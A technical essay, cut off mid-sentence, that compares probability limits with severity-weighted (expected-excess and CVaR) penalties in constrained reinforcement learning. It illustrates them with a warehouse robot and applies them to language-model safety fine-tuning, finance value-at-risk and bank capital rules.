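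Tabas and colleagues also propose a single indicator to limit the probability of violating *any* of the constraints, but they define it incorrectly. Their indicator equals 1 only when Cⱼ ≥ aⱼ for *all* j, so it limits the probability of violating every constraint at once. The error appears in both the preprint and the published paper. It doesn't affect their theorem, which treats one constraint at a time, or their experiment, which has only one constraint.

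In power systems, the paper's own field, the error could disable the penalty completely. Suppose one constraint sets an upper limit on a voltage and another sets a lower limit. The voltage can't violate both at once, so the indicator is always zero, even if the voltage is out of range all day.

The correct indicator is 1 when *at least one* constraint reaches its threshold:

I[C₁ ≥ a₁ or C₂ ≥ a₂ or … or Cₘ ≥ aₘ]

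The proof for a single constraint then applies unchanged, and a budget of δ limits the discounted share of steps with any violation.

Separate indicators can also limit that share through the union bound, which says that the probability of at least one event is no more than the sum of the events' probabilities:

P(any violation) ≤ δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₘ

To hold the overall probability to 10% with two constraints, a designer could give each a budget of 5%. If the policy uses both budgets fully, the overall probability is 10% when the violations never coincide but only 5% when they always do. In the second case, the policy has given up reward for safety that the designer didn't ask for. The combined indicator avoids this, but it has only one multiplier, so it can't hold a dangerous constraint to a stricter limit than a minor one.

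Extending the limit from single steps to whole episodes uses the same bound, applied to steps instead of constraints, so the two losses multiply. With three constraints and 100 steps, limiting the chance of any violation in an episode to 10% this way requires an average violation probability of at most 0.1 / 300, or about 0.03%, per constraint and step.

### Harm beyond the threshold

An indicator penalty with a threshold of 25 dollars is the same for breaking a 25-dollar crate as for toppling a 1,000-dollar shelf. With a budget of 1%, policy B fails because it breaks a crate in 20% of episodes. Policy C topples a shelf in only 0.5% of episodes, so it passes, and it would still pass if the shelf cost a million dollars.

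An indicator penalty can also lead training to favour the more damaging of two violations. Suppose the robot has two ways past a blocked aisle, and both do damage above the threshold. One does 30 dollars of damage, and the other does 1,000 dollars but saves a second. The penalty is the same for both, so training favours the second because it is faster.

Adding the running cost to the state can make violations worse. Under the fixed penalty of Jiang and colleagues, an episode that has crossed its limit receives the same total penalty whatever happens next, and the policy can use the state to detect that the limit has been crossed. With a limit of 12 dollars of damage, a robot that has caused 11 dollars has a strong reason to be careful, but once it reaches 13 dollars, the best policy for the rest of the episode is the one that would be best with no constraint. Ending the episode at the first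 violation prevents this, although it can't prevent a single disastrous step. A per-step indicator penalizes each further violating step, but the penalty doesn't depend on how bad the step is.

Harm below the threshold also incurs no penalty. A policy that does 24.99 dollars of damage in every episode satisfies the constraint even with a budget of zero. A separate limit on mean cost, with its own multiplier, can restrict this harm.

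To limit harm above the threshold, a designer can add a second indicator with a higher threshold and a smaller budget. For example, at most 1% of episodes may cost 25 dollars or more, and at most 0.01% may cost 500 dollars or more. Costs above 500 dollars still all get the same penalty, so the problem remains for them. Adding indicators at 26 dollars, 27 dollars and every whole dollar after that would fix this. Their sum is the number of whole dollars by which the cost exceeds 25, which, apart from the rounding, is the simplest severity-weighted penalty.

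## Severity-weighted penalties, which limit how bad violations are

If we stack indicators at closely spaced thresholds from a upwards, and shrink each penalty to match the spacing, their sum approaches the excess itself:

max(C − a, 0)

The excess equals C − a when the cost C is above the threshold a, and zero otherwise. It is also the integral of the indicator of C > x over all levels x above a. The mean of each indicator is P(C > x), so the expected excess is the integral of P(C > x) over those levels. For this reason Willem Klein Haneveld, who studied limits on the expected excess in stochastic programming in the 1980s, called them integrated chance constraints.

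Tabas and colleagues use max(C − a, 0) − δ as the penalty in the primal-dual method, which then enforces

E[max(C − a, 0)] ≤ δ

With a threshold of 25 dollars, policies A and B have an expected excess of zero, because neither ever costs more than 25 dollars. Policy C costs 1,000 dollars in 0.5% of episodes, so its expected excess is 0.005 × 975, or about 4.88 dollars. B therefore meets a budget of 50 cents and C does not, the reverse of the result under the 1% limit on the indicator. If the shelf cost a million dollars, C's expected excess would be about 5,000 dollars.

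Safe outcomes can't offset unsafe ones either, because the excess is never negative. The policy whose cost is −1 on 95% of steps and +19 on the rest has a mean cost of zero, but its expected excess over zero is 0.95.

### From expected excess to CVaR

A budget of 50 cents is hard to interpret on its own. It allows an excess of 5 dollars in 10% of episodes or an excess of 500 dollars in 0.1% of them. A short argument turns the budget into a limit on CVaR, the average cost of the worst share q of outcomes:

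1. Every cost is at most a plus its excess over a. The average cost of the worst share is therefore at most a plus the average excess within that share.
2. The worst share can't contain more than all of the excess, so the average excess within it is at most E[max(C − a, 0)] / q.

Together, these give

CVaR ≤ a + E[max(C − a, 0)] / q

for any threshold a. Once training has brought the expected excess down to δ, it follows that

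CVaR ≤ a + δ/q

This is Proposition 8 of Tabas and colleagues. They assume a continuous distribution of costs, but the argument above works without that assumption.

Their own proof uses a formula by Rockafellar and Uryasev, which shows that the best choice of a removes all the slack:

CVaR = min over a of ( a + E[max(C − a, 0)] / q )

To see why, suppose we raise a by a small amount. The first term rises by that amount. The excess of every outcome above a falls by the same amount, so the second term falls by P(C > a)/q times as much. The total falls if more than a share q of outcomes exceed a, and rises if fewer do. It is smallest when exactly a share q of outcomes exceed a, which makes a the VaR. At that threshold, every outcome in the worst share q has a cost of at least a and no other outcome has any excess, so both steps of the argument hold with equality.

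In the robot's hundred episodes, the VaR at q = 0.1 is 12 dollars, and the ten worst episodes exceed it by 180 dollars in total, or 1.80 dollars per episode averaged over all hundred. With a = 12, the formula gives 12 + 1.80/0.1 = 30 dollars, which matches the CVaR. With a = 20, the expected excess is 1.17 dollars and the bound is 31.70 dollars. With a = 40, the bound is 46 dollars.

The formula also works when the cutoff falls in the middle of an outcome, so we don't have to split the boundary episode by hand. For q = 0.025, the VaR is 30 dollars and the expected excess is 80 cents, so the CVaR is 30 + 0.80/0.025 = 62 dollars, the same answer as before.

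A single constraint limits the CVaR at every q, but the limit loosens quickly as q shrinks. With a = 0.2 and δ = 0.01, the worst 10% of outcomes average at most 0.3, the worst 1% at most 1.2 and the worst 0.1% at most 10.2. To limit the average of the worst 1% to 0.3, a designer would have to cut δ to 0.001.

For non-negative costs, a limit on mean cost is the special case a = 0, because the excess over zero is the cost itself. The bound on CVaR is then δ/q. Raising a above zero makes the severity-weighted penalty more selective. For example, to hold the average of the worst tenth to at most 30 dollars, a mean limit has to be 3 dollars, which rules out policies A and B. Setting a = 25 and δ = 0.5 gives the same guarantee, and both policies pass.

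Tabas and colleagues apply the penalty at every step, so their bound covers the worst share of steps under the occupation measure. Limiting the worst episodes means applying the threshold to each episode's total cost, which requires adding the running cost to the state.

### Setting the threshold

For a CVaR target b, the bound gives the budget δ = q(b − a). The threshold a is harder to choose, because the bound is tight only when a equals the VaR, and the VaR depends on the final policy, which is not known before training.

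The guarantee still holds with a badly chosen threshold a, but the constraint becomes stricter than the target requires. Setting a too low is usually worse than setting it too high, because each dollar below the VaR can raise the bound by up to 1/q − 1 dollars (9 dollars for q = 0.1), while each dollar above raises it by at most one dollar. For example, Policy A always costs 5 dollars, so its VaR and CVaR are both 5 dollars. With q = 0.1, a threshold of 6 dollars gives a bound of 6 dollars, and a threshold of 4 dollars gives a bound of 14 dollars. The threshold must still be below the target b, or no positive budget remains.

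#### Estimating it from a trial run

Tabas and colleagues first trained a policy with a = 0, measured its VaR on test runs, and used that value as the threshold for the final training. For a continuous distribution, the bound is nearly flat around its minimum, so a rough estimate of the VaR is enough, and their bound was nearly tight. But the trial and final policies are trained with different penalties, so their VaRs can differ. The researchers suggest repeating the trial to correct for this.

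#### Learning it with the policy

Chow and colleagues (2018) instead made the threshold one of the variables that training adjusts. Tabas and colleagues considered this approach but found it hard to extend to several agents.

*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple version of the idea. They run some warm-up episodes with the untrained policy and set *a* to the VaR of those costs. After each round of training, they take the share of episodes that cost at least *a*, subtract *q*, multiply the difference by a step size, and add the result to *a*. If *q* is 0.1, the step size is $20 and 16% of episodes reach the threshold, *a* rises by $1.20. This amounts to gradient descent on the Rockafellar-Uryasev expression, whose slope in *a* is 1 − P(C > *a*)/*q*.

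However, their multiplier λ rises when the sum of *a* and the average cost of all episodes exceeds the CVaR limit, whereas the CVaR formula adds *a* to the expected excess divided by q. At q = 0.1, Policy C has a VaR of zero and a mean cost of 5 dollars, so the sum is 5 dollars, although its CVaR is 50 dollars. The policy update penalises predicted tail costs, but λ can stabilise while the CVaR is still over the limit.

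Learning the threshold a can also trap training in a poor solution. Suppose the robot must follow either policy A or policy B, without mixing them, and the worst tenth of episodes may cost at most 30 dollars on average. Both policies meet this limit, and B earns more reward. If a starts at 5 dollars, B has an expected excess of 4 dollars and a bound of 45 dollars, so only A passes and training picks it. Every episode under A costs 5 dollars, which keeps a at about 5. If a starts at 25 dollars, both policies have a bound of 25 dollars, so training picks B and a stays at about 25.

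Kim and colleagues point out that earlier methods guarantee only a local optimum. Their method trains policies for a range of thresholds while learning a probability distribution over which threshold is best. They prove that it reaches the global optimum when there are finitely many states and actions, and they describe it as the first method for risk-constrained reinforcement learning with this guarantee.

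### Giving extremes more weight

Raising the excess to a power p gives a family of penalties. Setting p = 0 gives the indicator (if we set the penalty to zero when there is no excess), p = 1 gives the excess itself, and p = 2 gives a quadratic penalty. The table compares the average penalty of two policies, one that exceeds the threshold by 10 dollars in 10% of episodes and one that exceeds it by 100 dollars in 1% of episodes.

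| Exponent | 10 dollars over, in 10% of episodes | 100 dollars over, in 1% of episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 100 |

The expected excess can't distinguish between these policies because it is an average of the amount by which cost exceeds the threshold. The mean can't distinguish between policies A, B and C for much the same reason.

The quadratic penalty also gives a stronger guarantee deep in the tail. Within the worst share q, the average squared excess is at most δ/q, and the square of an average never exceeds the average of the squares. Therefore

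CVaR ≤ a + √(δ/q)

With a = 0.2 and δ = 0.001, the worst 10% of outcomes have an average cost of at most 0.3, as in the earlier example. The worst 1% have an average cost of at most about 0.52, compared with 1.2 under the linear penalty.

However, the estimate depends heavily on a few episodes. The single 100-dollar episode contributes 49% of the robot's total excess over 12 dollars and 84% of the total *squared* excess. A batch without such an episode gives a far lower average, so λ falls when it shouldn't. The budget is also in squared dollars, which are hard to relate to any harm the designer has in mind.

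A linear penalty can also be made steeper at higher thresholds. For example, the robot could lose 1 point for each dollar above 12 and another 2 points for each dollar above 50, so it would lose 88 + 100 = 188 points for a 100-dollar episode. Kim and colleagues use penalties of this form to limit spectral risk measures, which are weighted averages of the sorted costs where higher costs get at least as much weight as lower ones. Equal weights on all costs give the mean, and equal weights on only the worst share give CVaR. Each extra threshold allows one more step in the weights, and the error in approximating a spectral risk measure shrinks in proportion to the number of steps.

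### What the severity scale should measure

An indicator depends only on which costs are above the threshold. The expected excess also depends on how far those costs are above it, so changing the cost scale can change which policy looks safer.

With a threshold of 10 dollars, the expected excess is 0.2 × 15 = 3 dollars for policy B and 0.005 × 990 = 4.95 dollars for policy C, so C is worse. If the designer measures damage by its base-10 logarithm instead, the threshold becomes 1, the damage to the crate becomes about 1.4, and the damage to the shelf becomes 3. The expected excess is then about 0.08 for B and 0.01 for C, so B is about eight times as bad. The expected value of the indicator is 20% for B and 0.5% for C on either scale.

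Many standard tasks measure severity by duration. In the locomotion tasks that Tetteh and Fleming used, each step above a speed limit adds 1 to the cost, whether the robot is slightly over the limit or moving at twice the limit. Duration is a sensible measure for an overheating motor, but it can be badly wrong for collisions. A robot that leans lightly on a shelf for 20 steps has a cost of 20, while a robot that hits it once at full speed has a cost of 1. With a threshold of 5, only the robot that leans on the shelf is penalised, so training would favour the full-speed collision.

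The navigation tasks of He and colleagues have this weakness. Each step too close to an obstacle costs 1, and a collision ends the episode, so a quick crash can cost less than a long, careful pass through a narrow gap. In their results, the method with the lowest average cost (1.17) collided in 4% of runs, while their own method averaged 1.52 and collided in 1.7%. The results varied a lot between runs, so this difference could be chance, but the cost does allow a method that collides more often to have a lower average.

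Duration can also mean the longest unbroken stretch of unsafe steps. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) argues that one long violation is more harmful than several brief ones. It compares two paths with similar total costs, one with eight unsafe steps in a row and the other with at most three in a row. Its metric divides the longest unsafe stretch by the episode's length, takes the highest value in each batch of episodes, and averages these values over the batches during training.

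The metric does show differences that a count of unsafe steps misses. On one task, CPO and WCSAC were both in violation for 11% of their training steps, but in the last third of training CPO scored 0.20 and WCSAC scored 0.50. The true gap may be wider, because CPO's score for each batch is the worst of ten episodes, while each WCSAC batch contains only one episode.

But the lowest score on that task, 0.19, went to an algorithm whose final policy drove straight through the forbidden region and averaged nine unsafe steps per episode, against a limit of five. Eckel and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend reading the metric together with total cost. They proposed it for evaluation and left a training objective based on it to future work. If it were used as a penalty, a robot could also exploit it by leaving the forbidden region for a single step to restart the count and then going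 back in.

No single scale is right for every task. If both the force of a collision and the time spent near people matter, a designer can give each its own cost, threshold and multiplier, and so doesn't have to decide how much force is equivalent to one second near people.

### Rectified penalties for language models

Peng and colleagues use rectification, which replaces the cost of each response with max(C, 0) so that safe responses can't offset unsafe ones. This is the severity-weighted penalty with a threshold of zero. In their example with costs of −10 and +5, rectification raises the average from −2.5 to +2.5, which is above the limit of zero.

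The result depends on rectifying each cost before averaging. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) rectifies the average instead, so the penalty in this example is max(−2.5, 0) = 0, and negative costs still offset positive ones. The paper acknowledges that its method enforces safety only in expectation, and argues that enforcing it on every response would make training brittle.

Peng and colleagues' Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO) aims for an expected excess of exactly zero, which would make every response safe. Because no policy can have an expected excess below zero, they do not use the usual multiplier that rises and falls. Their multiplier, λ, increases by a step size times the average rectified cost and never decreases. They prove that if λ can grow without limit, the problem is equivalent to requiring every response to be safe.

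In practice, λ is capped, which weakens this guarantee. At the cap, an unsafe response with a cost of 1 is still worth giving if it scores more than λ extra points for helpfulness.

The algorithm's training updates also differ from the formula. The algorithm splits each batch into safe and unsafe responses, trains on helpfulness alone for the safe ones, and adds the cost term only for the unsafe ones. That term compares a response's cost with the model's usual cost at that point. It can therefore make an unsafe response more likely if the response is less harmful than usual, but it does not reward safe responses for being safe.

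Even so, RePO outperformed Safe RLHF, the standard method that limits average cost, on both safety and helpfulness. Starting from Alpaca-7B, a small language model, Safe RLHF raised the share of responses that the cost model rated safe from 44.0% to 90.6%, while RePO raised it to 96.1%. Starting from Llama3.2-3B, Safe RLHF raised the share from 41.6% to 76.7%, while RePO raised it to 91.5%. Average helpfulness fell in both cases with Safe RLHF and rose slightly with RePO.

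GPT-4, acting as an independent judge on a partly different set of prompts, also rated RePO safer than Safe RLHF, but it gave both methods much lower scores. It rated 51.2% of the Alpaca model's responses safe after Safe RLHF and 72.0% after RePO. Part of the gap between 96% and 72% probably arises because RePO trained on the same cost model that produced the 96% score.

Peng and colleagues treat the comparison as a test of rectification alone, but RePO also changes how it adjusts λ and how the two kinds of response enter the update. The main results report the share of safe responses and the average raw cost. These measures don't show how severe the remaining violations are, because a model could give safe responses more often while its worst responses stayed just as bad.

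It is also unclear how well these costs measure severity. Developers fit them partly to annotators' judgements of which of two responses is more harmful. A difference of 5 between two costs means that annotators would judge the higher-cost response more harmful about 99.3% of the time. Annotators might agree equally strongly that an insult is worse than a polite reply and that instructions for a weapon are worse than an insult, although the second difference in harm is far greater. Rectification is still useful for removing the offset, but the expected excess on this scale does not measure the expected amount of harm.

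#### Limits on each prompt, and on the whole distribution

Averaging over prompts leaves another loophole if the designer allows a small positive budget. With δ = 0.05, a model can give a response with a cost of 5 to every prompt of a type that makes up 1% of the data, if it is safe on all other prompts. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) avoids this by computing CVaR separately for each prompt, over the worst share of its possible responses. It works with low rewards instead of high costs, but the Rockafellar-Uryasev formula applies in the same way.

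To compare a new model with a reference model, Chittepu and colleagues sort each model's costs, measure how much lower the new model's cost is at each position, and require the average improvement to reach a minimum. Positions where the new model is worse count as zero. As written, this constraint still lets improvements on safe responses offset worse unsafe ones. Suppose half of the reference model's responses cost −5 and half cost +5, while the new model's cost −15 and +10. The safe half improves by 10 and the unsafe half counts as zero, so the average improvement is 5, even though the cost of the unsafe responses has doubled. Chittepu and colleagues note that this measure can't certify that the new model is better at every position. Their weighted version can put all the weight on the highest costs, in which case the improvement in this example is zero. They report more harmless responses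 than Safe RLHF, including on a separate benchmark of harmful requests.

*Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses a limit on average cost as the standard setup for its language-model experiments. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) explains that researchers adopted the average as a relaxation because a limit on every response is hard to enforce. The high-confidence guarantee in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) also applies to average harm, so harmless responses can still offset severely harmful ones.

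*Every Sample Counts* (2026) tests a stricter alternative that constrains each training example separately. In its safety experiments on Llama2-7b, constraints on the average made the model more likely to refuse unsafe prompts than a fixed penalty did, but the probability of refusal varied more from prompt to prompt.

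## Choosing between probability and severity

With a threshold of 20 dollars, the indicator penalty is larger for policy B, while the severity-weighted penalty is larger for policy C. Policy B exceeds the threshold by 5 dollars in 20% of episodes, and policy C exceeds it by 980 dollars in 0.5% of episodes. Policy A always costs 5 dollars, so it never exceeds the threshold.

| Policy | Violation probability | Expected excess | Indicator budget of 0.01 | Excess budget of 2 dollars |
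|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | passes | passes |
| B | 0.2 | 1 dollar | fails | passes |
| C | 0.005 | 4.90 dollars | passes | fails |

The reversal holds for any threshold *a* above zero and up to 25 dollars. In that range, B violates the threshold forty times as often as C, but C has the larger expected excess. B's expected excess is 0.2 × (25 − a), or 5 − 0.2a, while C's is 0.005 × (1,000 − a), or 5 − 0.005a. Above 25 dollars, the conflict disappears because B no longer violates the threshold, but setting the threshold that high means accepting broken crates.

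A policy that exceeds the budget can still be used in some episodes, because training can mix policies. Suppose the robot picks between A and C at random before each episode and picks C 40% of the time. Its expected excess is then 0.4 × 4.90 = 1.96 dollars, which is within the 2-dollar budget, and it topples a shelf in 0.2% of episodes. The budget therefore limits how often shelves fall to about one episode in 490.

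### How far one limit covers the other

If the cost can't exceed some maximum M, each violation has an excess of at most M − a, and every other outcome has none. Therefore

E[max(C − a, 0)] ≤ (M − a) × P(C ≥ a)

If the robot can do at most 1,000 dollars of damage, an indicator budget of 1% limits the expected excess to 9.80 dollars. Limiting it to 2 dollars would require an indicator budget of 2/980, or about 0.2%. That budget would rule out B, which violates the threshold a hundred times as often but has an expected excess of only 1 dollar. If the maximum damage is unknown, an indicator budget guarantees nothing about severity.

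Going the other way, we can apply Markov's inequality to the excess. For any t above zero,

P(C ≥ a + t) ≤ E[max(C − a, 0)] / t

If the expected excess over a 20-dollar threshold is 2 dollars, at most 2% of episodes can cost 120 dollars or more. The bound is useless for small overshoots. For an overshoot of at least 50 cents it equals 4, but a probability can never exceed 1. A policy that costs 20.01 dollars in every episode always violates the threshold, yet its expected excess is one cent.

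A designer can get around this by measuring the excess from a lower threshold. For example, setting a = 15 and allowing an expected excess of 5 cents keeps the probability of an episode costing 20 dollars or more to at most 0.05/5 = 1%. By the CVaR formula, the same allowance limits the average cost of the worst 1% of episodes to 15 + 0.05/0.01 = 20 dollars. A ceiling on CVaR at share q always limits the probability of exceeding that ceiling to at most q.

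The guarantee is stricter than the probability limit it replaces. A policy that breaks a 25-dollar crate in 0.6% of episodes meets the 1% limit, but it fails the guarantee because its expected excess over 15 dollars is 6 cents.

The buffered probability of failure, which R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Johannes Royset proposed in 2010 for designing structures, combines frequency and severity in one number. It is the share of worst outcomes whose average equals the threshold, so it rises when violations become more frequent or more severe. For a threshold of 20 dollars, it is 25% for both B and C, because the worst quarter of episodes averages 20 dollars under either policy. A designer who thinks one of them is clearly safer still has to decide whether to limit the probability or the severity of violations.

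### When only the breach matters

For some thresholds, the size of a violation makes little difference. An electric car that runs out of charge strands its driver whether the destination is one kilometre away or fifty. If a regulator will withdraw an operator's licence after any breach, the operator cares mostly about the probability of a breach.

Chemingui, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *SteinGate*, build this view into a training method. They divide each episode's cost by the budget and clip the result at 1, so with a budget of 25, episodes that cost 26 and 1,000 both count as 1. They argue that safety specifications almost always refer to a fixed threshold, and that once an episode has crossed it, the size of the breach is secondary.

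The method needs a reference distribution, which is the designer's description of acceptable clipped costs. It puts some probability on exactly 0, some on exactly 1, and spreads the rest over a smooth curve in between. Training then repeats three steps:

1. Run the policy and measure how far its clipped costs are from the reference. The measure for the smooth part is the kernelized Stein discrepancy, which needs only sampled costs and the slope of the reference's log-density. Having fewer violations than the reference, or more zero-cost episodes, adds nothing to the distance.
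2. Multiply the distance by a weight and add it to the reference's own risk. The sum serves as an upper estimate of the policy's risk.
3. If the estimate is within the risk budget, update the policy to increase reward. Otherwise, update it only to reduce cost.

The clipped cost measures differences below the threshold and ignores those above it, while the expected excess in the severity-weighted penalty does the reverse. SteinGate can therefore respond when safe episodes drift towards the limit, whereas the indicator and the excess don't change until an episode crosses it.

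On four navigation tasks with a budget of 25, SteinGate kept 98.7% to 99.8% of episodes within the budget late in training. Constrained policy optimization (CPO), which limits mean cost, kept 25.7% to 77.5% within it. EVO, which models extreme costs directly, was about as safe as SteinGate but earned much less reward on two of the tasks. Counting only episodes within the budget, EVO earned 3.68 against SteinGate's 9.77 on one and 3.23 against 12.65 on the other.

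Chemingui and colleagues also claim that their method makes violations less severe. Their main results table can't support this claim, because it gives only the share of episodes within the budget and the reward from those episodes.

The clipping also fits poorly with the paper's opening argument that one catastrophic failure can outweigh thousands of successful runs, which is a reason to weight violations by severity. Clipping would be harmless if every breach were a catastrophe, but the benchmark's budget of 25 is arbitrary, and an episode that costs 26 is barely worse than one that costs 25.

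The other argument for the indicator is that severity may be hard or impossible to measure, as with language-model costs fitted to annotators' comparisons. The indicator needs only a yes-or-no judgement about each outcome.

Giving every violation the same penalty assumes that all violations are equally severe, which is often less plausible than a crude severity scale. If a designer is sure that a toppled shelf is much worse than a broken crate, but can't say whether it is ten or a hundred times worse, either number would be more accurate than treating the two as equal. A designer who can only rank violations by severity can use a few indicators at rising thresholds, each with a smaller budget than the last.

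### When the size of the harm matters

One reason to weight a penalty by severity is that some breaches do more harm than others. The case for doing so is strongest when the task continues after a breach, because a fixed penalty gives the robot no further reason to be careful from then on.

*Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2024) fixes this by changing only the size of the penalties. The state still includes the running cost, as in the paper's fixed-penalty version. At the step where the total cost crosses the limit, the penalty is λ times the overshoot. At every later step, it is λ times that step's cost.

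Suppose the limit is 12 dollars and the robot has done 11 dollars of damage. A 2-dollar scrape takes the total to 13 and adds a penalty of λ. A 5-dollar scrape later in the episode adds 5λ, so the episode's penalty is 6λ, which is λ times its final excess of 6 dollars.

They prove that the best policy for a given λ is also the best policy under some limit on expected excess. As in the fixed-penalty version, the limit depends on how much reward would be lost by being perfectly safe. Here it is at most that loss divided by λ. If the loss is 20 points and λ is 10 points per dollar, the expected excess is at most 2 dollars.

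#### Investors with a limit on the probability of loss

Finance has a well-studied example of how a probability limit can affect someone who optimises against it. *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management* (Basak and Shapiro, 2001) models an investor who wants to be as well off as possible on a set date, subject to a limit on VaR. The limit caps the probability of ending below a chosen level of wealth, the floor, at a value such as 1%.

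In the model, the investor can buy protection against each state of the economy separately. Protection against the worst states costs the most per unit of probability because money is scarcest in them, but the limit counts only each state's probability. The cheapest way to comply is therefore to protect fully against the moderately bad states and leave the worst 1% uncovered.

The investor pays for this protection out of wealth in all the other states, including the worst ones, so a crash leaves the investor poorer than someone with no limit. Across the settings that Basak and Shapiro calculated, losses in the worst states were only 1% to 10% larger than without the limit.

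The limit also encourages gambling. If the market has fallen and the investor may or may not finish above the floor, the best strategy can be to hold more stocks than an unconstrained investor would. A recovery takes the investor back to the floor, and if the market falls further, the extra loss doesn't count against the limit.

They propose instead limiting the expected loss below the floor, counting zero when wealth is above it. This is the severity-weighted penalty, except that it weights each loss by the price of money in that state. They note that an unweighted version leads to similar behaviour. Under this limit, the investor buys partial protection against the worst states and ends up with more wealth in those states than without the limit. The investor never holds a larger share in stocks than an unconstrained investor would, and the probability of a loss also falls.

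Basak and Shapiro conclude that, in many realistic cases, losses in the worst states are two to ten times as large under the probability limit as under the expected-loss limit. Much of that range comes from comparing a loose limit of one kind with a tight limit of the other.

Their figures allow a fairer comparison, between limits that give similar expected losses. For an investor with logarithmic utility and a three-month horizon, a 1% probability limit produced an expected loss of 0.5% of initial wealth. Limiting the expected loss to the same 0.5% instead roughly halved the loss in the worst states. A 2.5% probability limit produced an expected loss of 1.1%, and losses in the worst states were about 1.6 times those under a 1% expected-loss limit. I think this factor of 1.6 to 2 better indicates how much changing the kind of limit reduces worst-state losses on its own.

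The result also depends on the model. In *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management Using Options*, Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2013) added sudden price jumps and found that the investor moved towards protecting every state, which reduced the problem.

Similarly, a policy trained under an indicator budget will tend to commit the violations that it would have to give up the most reward to avoid. In the investor's market, those are also the most harmful violations, but in a warehouse they might not be. If the robot can avoid the tall shelf without losing time, but avoiding crates means a long detour, a policy trained with an indicator penalty will avoid the shelf and use its budget for collisions with crates.

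#### Bank capital rules

The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, has moved from VaR to a severity measure. Banks must hold capital to absorb losses on the instruments they trade, and from the late 1990s large banks could calculate the amount from VaR. Trading losses in the 2008 financial crisis showed that the requirements were too low. The committee's *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2012) proposed replacing VaR with expected shortfall, or CVaR.

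The Basel Committee (2016) changed from VaR to expected shortfall to help ensure "prudent capture of 'tail risk'", and kept the new measure in its revised standard of 2019. According to the committee's *The market risk framework* (2019), expected shortfall makes up for VaR's shortcomings in capturing the risk of extreme losses.

Severity is a natural choice for this purpose because capital has to cover the loss itself. A bank that knows only how often losses exceed some level doesn't know how much to set aside. The Committee's decision is weaker evidence for using severity in cases like the stranded car, where the size of the shortfall hardly matters.

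Risk.net's *In-depth introduction* to expected shortfall reported that regulators still wanted to use VaR for back-testing, which compares a bank's past forecasts with its actual losses. Frequencies are easy to check. If a bank's VaR forecasts at q = 0.01 are right, losses should exceed them on about one day in a hundred, and a supervisor can count those days. Checking an average of extreme losses is harder because it requires accurate figures for a handful of very bad days.

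#### Graded safety scores for language models

OpenAI used a severity-dependent penalty in training GPT-5, as Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe. Its earlier models had learned either to comply with a request or to refuse it. The newer method scores the response instead. One reward model rates its helpfulness h from 0 to 1, and another rates its safety s from 0 to 1. A response that follows the content policy gets s = 1, a borderline or minor violation gets something in between, and a severe or definite violation gets 0. The reward is

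h × s

A violation therefore reduces the reward by h × (1 − s), so worse violations lose more. However, the method has no budget and no multiplier, so it doesn't guarantee any limit on how often violations happen or how bad they are. A fully helpful response with a safety score of 0.6 gets a higher reward than a perfectly safe response with a helpfulness score of 0.5. The scale also stops at zero, so once a response is a definite violation, making it more dangerous doesn't reduce the reward further. For the worst outcomes, this penalty therefore behaves like an indicator.

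Yuan and colleagues measured how severe the remaining failures were, as well as how many there were. They trained two models that were meant to differ only in the safety method, and had another model grade how harmful each unsafe response was. With the new method, a smaller share of the unsafe responses were graded moderate or high, and a larger share were graded low or negligible. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of the unsafe responses from GPT-5 Thinking were in the top two grades, compared with 42.7% for the older o3. These models differ in many other ways, so the safety method may explain only part of that gap.

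Percentages of this kind can mislead because they cover only unsafe responses. A model that produced the same number of dangerous responses but many more mild failures would also look better. Human reviewers avoided this problem by rating every response on a four-point scale. The share of responses with the worst rating fell by a third in the controlled pair and by half between o3 and GPT-5 Thinking.

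The controlled pair also showed a small version of the conflict between B and C. On malicious requests for help with illegal activity, the model trained with the new method gave slightly more unsafe responses than the model trained to refuse. Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were probably less harmful, so the new method may have been better by severity on these prompts even though it was worse by frequency.

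However, the experiment does not isolate the effect of grading by severity. The new method also used different examples of good responses and rewarded the model for offering safe alternatives, and these changes could have made failures milder without any graded penalty.

### Setting the limits

A designer can choose a penalty and its settings by answering the questions below. The figures are for a robot that runs 10,000 episodes a year.

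1. Does the limit apply to a step or to an episode? The robot's owner pays for all the damage in a run, so the threshold goes on the episode's total.
2. Is a larger violation worse, and can anyone say by how much? If it isn't worse, an indicator is enough. If it is, and the cost is in a unit such as dollars or minutes of downtime, the expected excess is the better choice. If people can only put the harms in order, several indicators at rising thresholds are safer than an invented scale.
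3. Can the learner do more harm after a violation? If so, the penalty has to keep growing with the damage, or the episode has to end at the violation.
4. Where does *a* come from? For an indicator, it should be a line that means something outside training, such as a legal limit or the damage that triggers an insurance claim. The same goes for the expected excess if the owner cares about damage above a particular level. If the real target is CVaR, a trial run can supply the threshold, as it did for Tabas and colleagues.
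5. How large can δ be? For an indicator, divide the number of violations the owner would accept in a year by the number of episodes. Twenty violations give δ = 0.002. For the expected excess, do the same with money. If the owner can absorb 5,000 dollars a year above the threshold, δ is 50 cents.
6. What is the worst way to spend that budget? With a = 20, toppled shelves alone could use up the 50 cents at a rate of one in every 1,960 episodes, or about five a year. If five is too many, δ has to be smaller, or the shelves need an indicator of their own at a higher threshold.

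The share q matters only if the owner prefers to limit the average of the worst outcomes. If the worst 1% may average at most 70 dollars, the earlier formula δ = q(b − a) gives a budget of 0.01 × (70 − 20) dollars, or 50 cents again. A smaller q shrinks the budget in proportion. It also makes the result harder to test, because the worst 0.1% of 1,000 test episodes is a single episode.

### Imposing both limits

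A designer should consider limiting both probability and severity when the threshold matters in itself and the harm beyond it also varies. The robot's owner might have a contract that allows twenty violations a year and also be unable to absorb more than 5,000 dollars of damage above the threshold. Each limit then gets its own multiplier, and the adjusted reward for an episode is

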